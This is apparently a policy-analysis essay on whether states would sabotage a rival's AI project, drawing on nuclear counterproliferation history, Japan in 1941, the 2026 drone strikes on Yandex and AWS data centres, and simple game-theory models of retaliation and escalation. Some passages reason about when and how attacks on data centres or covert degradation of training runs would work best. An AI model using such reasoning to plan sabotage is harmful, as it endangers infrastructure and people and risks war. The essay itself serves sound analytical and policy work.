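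Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially accepted responsibility. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials told reporters that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but sceptics such as the researcher Ivanka Barzashka pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. Horschig considers that Stuxnet backfired by encouraging Iran to go further. But it did not start a war, which may matter more to a government considering covert sabotage than the length of the delay.

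### Iran since June 2025

Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended after 12 days. Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. But the two countries exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, so the 2025 attack is consistent with the finding that strikes on nuclear facilities usually follow violence between the states involved.

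Estimates of the delay differed widely from the start:

- The US Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment, which leaked within days, put it at a few months.
- The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

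Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran may need years to replace a large enrichment plant, but if it can still reach its uranium stockpile, it could finish enriching that material much sooner in a small hidden plant. The IAEA last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That figure dates from the day the war began, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

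A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November 2026 the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect; the 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

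The strikes clearly did great physical damage, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about what remains. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, worse intelligence makes a government more likely to build a weapon and its rival more likely to attack by mistake. Seventeen months after the first strikes, the attackers may face a weaker opponent but no longer be able to measure its progress.

### Japan in 1941

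In the nuclear cases, the attacker usually already had the weapon it feared its rival would get. Japan in 1941 is closer to an excluded state. It got roughly 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan had enough oil in reserve for perhaps two years, and less if it went to war. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

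The political scientist Dale Copeland uses Japan as a leading example in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence on trade can lead to peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued trade is worth 40 to a state, losing it is worth −60, and war is worth −10. If *t* is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth 40*t* − 60(1 − *t*) = 100*t* − 60, which is better than war when *t* is above 0.5. Two states can therefore depend equally on trade while only the one that expects to lose it has a reason to fight.

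On this reading, Japanese leaders attacked because they expected exclusion to make them steadily weaker. Their oil was running down, and the United States was building a much larger navy. They knew they would probably lose a long war against an economy more than five times the size of their own, but they thought their chances would be even worse if they waited until 1943.

One objection is that Japan brought the embargo on itself. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States imposed each restriction in response to a further step in Japan's expansion. Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China and Indochina, which it refused to do, so it was not strictly excluded. A defender of Copeland could reply that the same commitment problem applied, because withdrawal would have left Japan dependent on American goodwill, with no guarantee that Washington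 would not ask for more.

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder instead blames Japan's political system, in which the army and navy each got the expansion it wanted and the country ended up with more enemies than it could fight. If he is right, a different Japanese government might not have gone to war over the same embargo. Both explanations can be partly true, since an embargo can strengthen the officers who already want to fight.

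Japan also attacked to seize the Dutch oilfields, which could replace its lost imports. It raided Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it did so. By contrast, an excluded state that wrecked a data centre would gain only time, and Pearl Harbor suggests it might not gain much. Six of the eight battleships that Japan sank or damaged there returned to service, and Japan lost the war.

### What carries over to AI

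Nearly all the attackers in the nuclear cases were stronger than their targets, which may not be a coincidence. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict over new nuclear programmes, finds that such conflict is more likely when the gap in power is large to begin with, and not especially likely when a rising state draws level with its rival. A state that could not obtain the AI capability itself would usually be weaker than its rival, or at best its equal. On that evidence, the United States would be more likely to attack a Chinese project than China would be to attack an American one.

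States without the bomb sometimes wanted to attack a rival that had it or nearly had it. Fuhrmann reports three cases, all involving Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Egypt had plans to destroy it in 1967. Libya looked for partners for a strike after the Osirak raid and found none. Iraq, already at war with the United States, fired missiles at it in 1991 and missed by a wide margin. These cases suggest that weak states held back at least partly because they lacked the means to succeed. A state with good cyber forces or long-range missiles might not face that limit when attacking a data centre.

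The Allied raids in Norway are the closest precedent for a race that nobody has yet won. Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did, so they attacked the plant that supplied its heavy water. They later learned that the German project had never come close to a bomb. But they were already at war with Germany, so the raids did not risk starting a war.

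The fear of starting a war would be much greater between nuclear powers. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities and asked American officials how they would react. It did not attack, despite its huge advantage. But Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They draw on Copeland's earlier book, *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which argues that great powers start major wars when they fear deep decline. Copeland thinks that when there are only two great powers, even one no stronger than its rival may take this risk. If he is right, the United States and China are a more dangerous pair than the nuclear record suggests.

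The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have sharply different foreign-policy interests, both of which statistically raise the risk of an attack. But states have mostly targeted autocracies, and none of the strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey hit a democracy, which again makes a Chinese project a likelier target than an American one. This pattern is not a reliable guide, because Israel and the United States carried out so many of the attacks that it may partly reflect which enemies they had.

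An excluded state would also find it hard to time an attack. *Attacking the Atom* found that peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes modestly and that wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. The successful attacks came well before the threat was imminent, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least support. At that stage, an excluded state would have little evidence that an AI project was dangerous. Leaders who feared a rival's atomic bomb after 1945 knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have seen nothing comparable from AI to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

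The record also undercounts abandoned plans. Everyone can see a bombed reactor, but historians learn of an abandoned plan only if someone opens an archive or writes a memoir. Suppose they know of ten attacks and ten abandoned plans, so that half of the known cases ended in an attack. If only one abandoned plan in three is known, there were really 30, and the share falls to a quarter. China and Russia have opened far fewer of their files than the United States has, so the undercount is probably largest for two of the states that matter most here. Covert sabotage creates the opposite error. When a centrifuge or a server fails for no obvious reason, its owner may blame bad engineering, and a successful attack goes uncounted.

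## Could an attack take an AI capability away?

In the sabotage condition, *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents the loss the excluded state fears. The worked examples use an illustrative value of 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, a state with no AI of its own and no prospect of an offset should attack only if *s* is above 0.4. Whether a real attack could exceed that threshold depends on what it would destroy and how quickly the leading state could replace it.

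### What would survive

Chips would probably be the most serious loss, because fire, blast and water can all ruin them and only a few factories make replacements. But a government could take chips from other users. If a decisive project needed a fifth of a country's AI chips and an attack destroyed half of them, the government could still give the project all it needed and let ordinary customers go without. The surviving chips would have to be the right kind, with connections fast enough to train a large model together, which not every data centre has.

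How long a data centre stays shut depends on whether it has lost its electricity or its equipment. A substation fault once cut power to a data centre owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Power returned at 15:30 and everything was working by midnight, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*. Replacement transformers, cooling systems and servers, however, can take months to arrive.

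Model weights are much harder to destroy, because a company can keep copies at several sites and an attacker would have to reach them all. The weights still need chips to run on, so an attack on a finished system's data centres would reduce the number of copies the leading state could run, but the state could still run some.

Algorithms survive almost any attack. Anyone can read the published ones, and the researchers who developed the unpublished ones mostly work in offices away from the data centres. A state could try to kill those researchers, as Israel killed nuclear scientists in Iran in June 2025, but at a large laboratory many people know how the models work.

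### Stopping a run, delaying a programme and ending it

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so an attack that stops a training run does not necessarily waste the work already done. Suppose a hypothetical run takes 100 days, an attack destroys the data centre on day 60, and the developer needs 14 days to move to another site. If an up-to-date copy of the weights survives elsewhere and training resumes at the same speed, the run finishes on day 114.

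- If it has a day-old copy elsewhere and the new site is just as large, the run finishes 15 days late.
- If the new site has half as many chips, the run finishes 56 days late.
- If it also has no copy and must start again, the run finishes 174 days late.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise another possibility, that hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training results are hard to predict, so the developer might blame bad luck. Recent backups would contain the same flaw, although a developer that noticed it could return to an earlier copy. The attacker could not easily tell whether the sabotage had worked, so it would be a poor basis for feeling safe.

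Delaying a whole programme is harder than stopping one run, because the attacker has to destroy more computing power than the leading state can quickly replace or borrow from other uses. An attack would end the programme only if that state could not rebuild or chose not to. Syria did not rebuild its reactor after Israel's 2007 raid, but it had depended on foreign help. The United States, by contrast, designs its own AI chips and has plenty of money. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

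An attacker might do more lasting harm by hitting a facility that has no substitute. Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only optical-fibre plant in April and May 2025, and it was still idle nearly a year later, according to Militarnyi's *The Only Fiber Optic Plant in Russia Shut Down*. Taiwan's chip factories are the nearest equivalent in AI, though existing data centres would keep running without them.

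### When a few months are enough

A delay is most valuable when the excluded state is about to become safe by some other means. In the illustration below, the leading state's AI will be ready in month 12, and the state will need three more months to turn it into a usable advantage. The excluded state will have adequate protection in month 18, perhaps from its own AI or from nuclear forces its rival cannot find.

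| | No attack | Two-month delay | Four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state's AI is ready | Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 16 |
| Leading state could use it decisively | Month 15 | Month 17 | Month 19 |
| Excluded state has protection | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Period of danger | 3 months | 1 month | None |

The four-month delay removes the danger. If protection would not be ready until month 36, the same delay would only shorten the period of danger from 21 months to 17, and the leading state would still have ample time to act. A state that is far behind needs a delay of years, or a series of attacks.

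The delay also depends on when the attack happens. Suppose the project will not need a data centre until month 8, and rebuilding it takes six months. If the excluded state destroyed the building in month 1, its rival could replace it by month 7 and lose no time. An attack in month 8 would delay the project by the full six months. The excluded state therefore has a reason to wait until late in the project, when it may also know least about what its rival is doing.

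A real government would not know how much delay it needed. Suppose it thinks that any figure between zero and 12 months is equally likely, and that an attack has an 80 per cent chance of doing the intended damage. If that damage causes a six-month delay, *s* is 0.8 × 6/12 = 0.4, which is the break-even point. If backups and spare capacity reduce the delay to two months, *s* falls to about 0.13, and sabotage is clearly worse than waiting.

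### Exposed buildings and spare capacity

Hendrycks and colleagues think a determined state could disable almost any rival's AI project. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because spies, insiders and hackers could do enough damage. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult to engineer, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively hard. The rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

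Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage would be difficult because a country can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. They add that distributed cloud computing and decentralised training, which spreads the work over many sites, make AI less dependent on any one building. Cyberattacks alone might not stop a project, and a sufficiently motivated military could put its data centres underground despite the cost.

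Having many sites protects a project only if the surviving ones can finish it. Suppose a rival has ten equal data centres and an attack on each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. If one surviving centre could finish the project, the attacker would have to destroy all ten, with a 35 per cent chance of success. If the project needed at least three, destroying eight would be enough, and the chance would rise to 93 per cent.

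In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that all current large AI projects are vulnerable because they need so many chips in one place. The commenter concedes that AI development may come to need less centralised computing, and says states should try to preserve the vulnerability. The point about vulnerability seems right for the largest training runs. If only one campus in a country can carry out a run, destroying that campus delays the run until another is built or assembled. The argument is weaker for a project that can accept some loss of efficiency by working on several smaller models or using slower connections between sites.

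### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Until 2026 this dispute was mostly theoretical. On 23 September, Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres, and by 8 October it had damaged or destroyed centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). A strike on the first day disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

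Ukrainian drones then hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days. The dates and damage in the table come from *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

| Date in October | Site | Immediate result | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire and complete shutdown | Two |
| 9 | Kaluga region | Damage to part of the infrastructure | None reported |
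| 11 | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One |

The first strike reduced connectivity on Yandex's network to around 70 per cent of normal, according to monitoring figures reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its five other sites, but two of them came under attack within days. People had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments. Yandex arranged for three competing cloud companies to help its customers move.

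Most services recovered much faster than the buildings could be repaired. In mid-October, RFE/RL's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reported that replacement equipment might take up to six months to arrive. But on 29 October, Yandex said the main functions of all its services were working again, though engineers were still restoring the rest (Moskva News Agency's *Работа всех сервисов «Яндекса» для пользователей и бизнеса восстановлена* (2026)).

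Copies protected data from permanent loss. In November, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of the customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). Customers who used Yandex's backup service lost nothing, according to Anadolu's *Yandex, bulut hizmetindeki verilerin yüzde 97'sine erişimi yeniden sağladı*. By 2 December, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files in Yandex Disk, its consumer storage service (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026)).

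These figures suggest that an attack on data centres would rarely destroy model weights if the developer had taken ordinary precautions. But the figures are a poor guide to how fast AI training recovers. All three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI were at sites that shut down, and as of 12 October the company had not disclosed whether the machines were damaged. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The paper predicts that the strikes will set Russian AI back further but have little effect on the global race, because Russia may already be three to five years behind.

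The United States would be a much larger target than the three Yandex sites, which have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Running at full power all year, those sites would use about 1 terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly 0.5 per cent of what American data centres used in 2024. The Yandex sites were also within range of Ukrainian drones, whereas China and Russia would have to reach the main American clusters from much further away.

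### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days after the second Iran war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out fires.

Recovery has been slow. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Haranas describes AWS's Bahrain region as effectively offline. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has given no completion date. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

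Availability zones protect against a fire or power cut at one site, but a hostile state can hit several sites on the same day, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out. The ten-site example above treats each attack as independent, but if one new weapon or software flaw worked against every site, the chance of destroying all ten could be close to 90 per cent instead of 35. Copies in another country are safer from attack, though easier for a foreign spy to reach.

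### Did the attackers want to deny AI?

None of the three governments cited a rival's future AI as its reason. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the strikes as retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes them as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. When the first drones hit Sasovo, it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre, which occupies part of the former premises of a machine-tool plant.

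Russia's Defence Ministry said that the Ukrainian centres processed intelligence for the armed forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Both claims are about the current war. Attacks on cloud services also hurt the enemy's economy, whatever the official reason.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres probably damaged Russia's AI capabilities, the effect emphasised in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). But their purpose seems to have been to harm Russia more generally, with the damage to AI as a side effect. Russia was so far behind in AI that Ukraine had little reason to fear it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

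Iran comes closer to the excluded state in this respect, since it cannot match American AI and has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a huge planned AI campus. The Council on Foreign Relations says the project is reportedly under review. If Iran's attacks and threats contributed to that, they have affected AI capacity that does not yet exist. But Iran, like Russia and Ukraine, acted during a war that had already begun, so their strikes are weak evidence of what a state at peace would risk.

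### When this year looks like the last chance

The strikes have made governments think about protection. Russia's digital ministry is discussing security measures for Yandex with the Defence Ministry, and the Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Such measures lower *s* once finished, but until then they can give a rival a reason to attack early.

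In an earlier example, attacking now was worth 3 and waiting a year to learn whether the danger was real was worth 11.4, assuming an attack would work just as well next year. Suppose instead that new defences will cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 by then. If the danger proves real, sabotage next year will prevent a loss of 20 and cost 12, for a net gain of 8. There is a 30 per cent chance of that, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 from attacking now. The excluded state would attack before it knew whether its rival was dangerous, because an attack after it found out would achieve too little.

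The change happens when next year's *s* falls below 0.22. Protection then creates the same commitment problem as the sudden shifts in power that Fearon and Powell studied.

An underground data centre would take longer to build, giving a rival more time to watch the work and attack before it was finished. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, Hendrycks and colleagues' multiplier implies four and a half to seven and a half years for an underground one. In October, Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building. An attack on an unfinished building may destroy few chips, however, if the owner has yet to install them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying large data centres, since even rumours of such work could alarm a rival. Wildeford and Delaney consider the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens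 its projects and threatens massive retaliation, but they call it risky.

The order in which the leading state adds protection could matter as much as the amount. It can store copies of its weights elsewhere and reserve spare computing capacity long before it could finish an underground building. If these quicker measures cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.35 before the rival could react, the rival would gain 10.5 and lose 12 by attacking immediately, so it would no longer have reason to strike before the slower work was complete. The leading state would also have to let its rival know about the copies and spare capacity, or the rival might still believe that *s* was 0.5 and attack.

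## How could sabotage lead to war?

In the sabotage condition, *e* is the added chance of a major war. The worked examples set it at 0.1, and a government could arrive at such a figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to war. If the victim retaliates 60 per cent of the time, the attacker answers half of those retaliations, and one such exchange in three becomes a major war, then *e* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1. These numbers are invented. The real ones would depend mostly on who the victim thought was responsible and what it expected to happen next.

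### Retaliation in kind

A government that loses a data centre to sabotage will want to retaliate. It can keep its response limited most easily if the attacker has data centres of its own. Ukraine hit Yandex's buildings after Russia had begun striking Ukrainian data centres, and both sides could see the connection.

If the excluded state has little AI of its own, the leading state has no equivalent project to attack in return. It would have to pick something else, perhaps a power station or a naval base, and the two governments might disagree about what counts as an equal response. The leading state may believe it has lost the most valuable project in its history, while the excluded state may believe it only damaged an empty building and regard the retaliation as the real start of the fighting. MAIM includes an escalation ladder meant to make such steps more predictable.

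Attacks can escalate even when both sides try only to match the damage they suffered. If each government overvalues its own losses by a quarter, the first reply is 1.25 times as heavy as the original attack, and the sixth is nearly four times as heavy.

Victims sometimes avoid escalation by keeping quiet about an attack, as Syria largely did after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. That would be harder for the owner of a large data centre. A cloud company has to explain an outage to its customers and shareholders, and journalists and politicians would soon ask who caused it.

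### Blaming the wrong state

If the sabotage is covert, the victim may not know whom to punish. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American military computers. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

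A state can also plant false evidence. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea used code that resembled North Korean work. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Victims are more likely to wrongly blame a state that has attacked them before. Suppose that punishing the right state is worth 10 to the victim and punishing the wrong one is worth minus 30. Retaliation then makes sense only if the victim is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked it. If China had carried out nine of the last ten attacks on American laboratories, American officials might start out 90 per cent sure that it was behind the next one, and punish China for something Russia did. Russia could foresee this, so it would have less reason to hold back.

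*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers after a global cyberattack. To shape their response, participants most needed to establish who was responsible. A real government might also have to ask whether an AI had acted without any state's orders, which would leave nobody to retaliate against.

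### Systems that share a building

Most data centres do more than one job. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and some of the same companies train or host leading AI models. An attacker that wanted only to stop a training run might also cut off an army's logistics software or a hospital's records. If patients died, the leading state's public would hardly care that the attacker had meant only to stop the training run.

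Malicious software can spread even further. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, through accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. It crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

Sabotage would be most dangerous if it hit systems that nuclear forces also use. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton pointed out that some satellites and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to weaken the conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. An attack on an AI data centre could be misread in the same way if armed forces used the centre to process warnings of missile launches. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it might consider using nuclear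 weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on its population, infrastructure or nuclear warning systems. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Sabotage may also look like the start of a larger attack. A state planning a major war would want to begin by disrupting its enemy's computers and electricity, so the victim might not be able to tell the two apart for the first few hours.

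The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could attack because each feared that the other would attack out of the same fear. He compared them to a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet downstairs. Both would be glad if the burglar left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

The table gives one state's losses in an illustrative version of the problem. Its rival's losses are the same.

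| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | 30 |
| **State strikes** | 10 | 20 |

Neither state wants a war, since a state loses 10 if it strikes a peaceful rival and nothing if both hold back. If the rival strikes, a state loses 30 by holding back and 20 by striking too. When the rival strikes with probability *p*, a state that holds back expects to lose 30*p*, and a state that strikes expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 10 + 10*p*. Striking is better when 30*p* > 10 + 10*p*, so when *p* is above one half.

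Peace and a war in which both sides strike are both equilibria of this game, because a state does best to keep the peace if it expects peace and to attack if it expects an attack.

Sabotage can lead to war between two states that would otherwise both have held back. Suppose each initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will strike, so that its expected loss is 3 if it holds back and 11 if it strikes. The excluded state then wrecks a data centre and plans to stop there. The leading state raises its estimate to 40 per cent. Its expected loss is now 12 if it holds back and 14 if it strikes, so it still waits. But the excluded state doesn't know this. It knows it has frightened the leading state and guesses that the chance of a strike is now 55 per cent. That makes its own expected loss 16.5 if it holds back and 15.5 if it strikes, so it strikes, although it never wanted a war and its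 rival had decided to wait.

Schelling described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of the other's fear makes an attack more likely than it was at first. The effect is clearest when neither government knows how nervous the other is. Suppose each thinks its rival's leader is equally likely to be any of five kinds. One kind will strike whatever happens. The other four will strike if they think the chance of being attacked is above 15, 35, 50 and 70 per cent respectively.

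| Step in the reasoning | Chance that the rival strikes | Who else would strike at that level of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | Leaders with a threshold of 15 per cent |
| 2 | 40 per cent | Leaders with a threshold of 35 per cent |
| 3 | 60 per cent | Leaders with a threshold of 50 per cent |
| 4 | 80 per cent | Leaders with a threshold of 70 per cent |
| 5 | 100 per cent | Nobody is left |

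At the first step, only the leaders bent on war are expected to strike, but each later step adds another kind of leader, until even the calmest expects an attack. If the most nervous of the other four kinds had a threshold of 25 per cent instead of 15, the reasoning would stop at the first step and the chance of a strike would stay at 20 per cent. So two crises that look similar from outside could end very differently.

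The threshold for striking first depends on how much a state gains by not being caught off guard. In the first table, a state loses 10 more if it is struck first than if both sides strike at the same time. If well-hidden forces reduced that difference to 2, a state would strike only if it thought an attack was more than 83 per cent likely. If AI instead reduced a state's loss from striking first from 10 to 4, the threshold would fall from 50 per cent to 29 per cent.

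The estimate of *p* may be the harder part to control. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that what nations believe about AGI, and about the advantage of getting it first, could matter as much as the technology. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists other worries, including bad advice from AI systems that planners can't inspect and autonomous weapons that act too fast for anyone to stop a clash from spreading.

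In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable. In Schelling's terms, a shorter period of doubt leaves less time for a false alarm. But faster development could also make the shift in power more sudden, and the commitment problem makes sudden shifts hard to bargain over. Faster development might therefore lead to fewer accidental wars but more deliberate ones.

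### Nuclear weapons and covert sabotage

An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival could end in the destruction of the attacker's own cities. That risk is the main reason to expect restraint between the United States, China and Russia, but it may not prevent smaller acts. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. The more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer it looks to fight at a lower level.

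The usual example is the Kargil conflict of 1999. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistan sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir, and India drove them back but kept its own forces on its side of the line. Some scholars think Pakistan's new weapons encouraged the incursion, and others make the compatible claim that the fear of nuclear war kept the conflict small.

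The sabotage condition gives the same result for AI. The table uses the earlier values for a state with no AI of its own and no prospect of an offset, except for the chance of success and the risk of war. The new values for those two are also invented.

| | Chance of success | Added chance of war | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open missile strike | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 20 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 0.05 | 9 | 8 |

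The state would reject the missile strike and choose covert sabotage, even though sabotage is less likely to work. A more terrible war would make sabotage more tempting only if fear of that war also made the victim less likely to escalate. If the loss from war rose from 80 to 200 and nothing else changed, the expected loss from covert sabotage would be 14, and the state would wait. It would choose sabotage only if the added chance of war fell below 0.025.

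Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about a race to superintelligence. Full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as letting its rival build superintelligence, but retaliation would not be certain, because the victim would want to avoid nuclear war too. They think non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because such attacks seem less provocative. They do not rule out the use of small nuclear weapons, and note that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes.

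Covert sabotage could also lead to war by creating Fearon's problem of private information. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its own strength, while its rival, which knew about the damage, would expect to win.

### Would a leader accept the risk of nuclear war?

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a leader might risk war. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy demanded their removal. His aide Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

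A one-in-three chance of nuclear war is a very high risk to accept. If sabotage added that much risk and had a 50 per cent chance of preventing domination, a leader who considered domination and nuclear war equally bad would have reason to attack only if domination was more than 67 per cent likely without the attack.

Kennedy also did not attack. Several advisers wanted air strikes on the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that a leader will risk nuclear war to stop a rival's weapons than that a leader will destroy them. The United States also had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, whereas an excluded state would probably be the weaker side. Khrushchev may be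 the closer comparison, because he took a large gamble to catch up.

Much of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis came from events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but he decided to wait. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader creates a situation that might get out of hand instead of threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately, which few would believe. Sabotaging a nuclear power's most prized technology would create such a situation whether or not the saboteur intended it.

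An AI adviser might have made the Cuban missile crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues report that the strategist Kenneth Payne suggested a system built to assume rational opponents could have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives two reasons why a great power might lash out. It might fear that its rival would subjugate it, or that superintelligence, once released, would endanger everyone. The second fear could motivate even a leader who completely trusted the rival's intentions.

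### The record of cyberattacks

Past cyberattacks have mostly led to limited responses or none. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber conflict between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found it in only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. They recorded just over 100 incidents, most of them mild, and none started a war.

More serious attacks since then have followed the same pattern. Iran is the leading suspect in an attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, two years after Stuxnet became public. The United States answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. In May 2019, Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas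 hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

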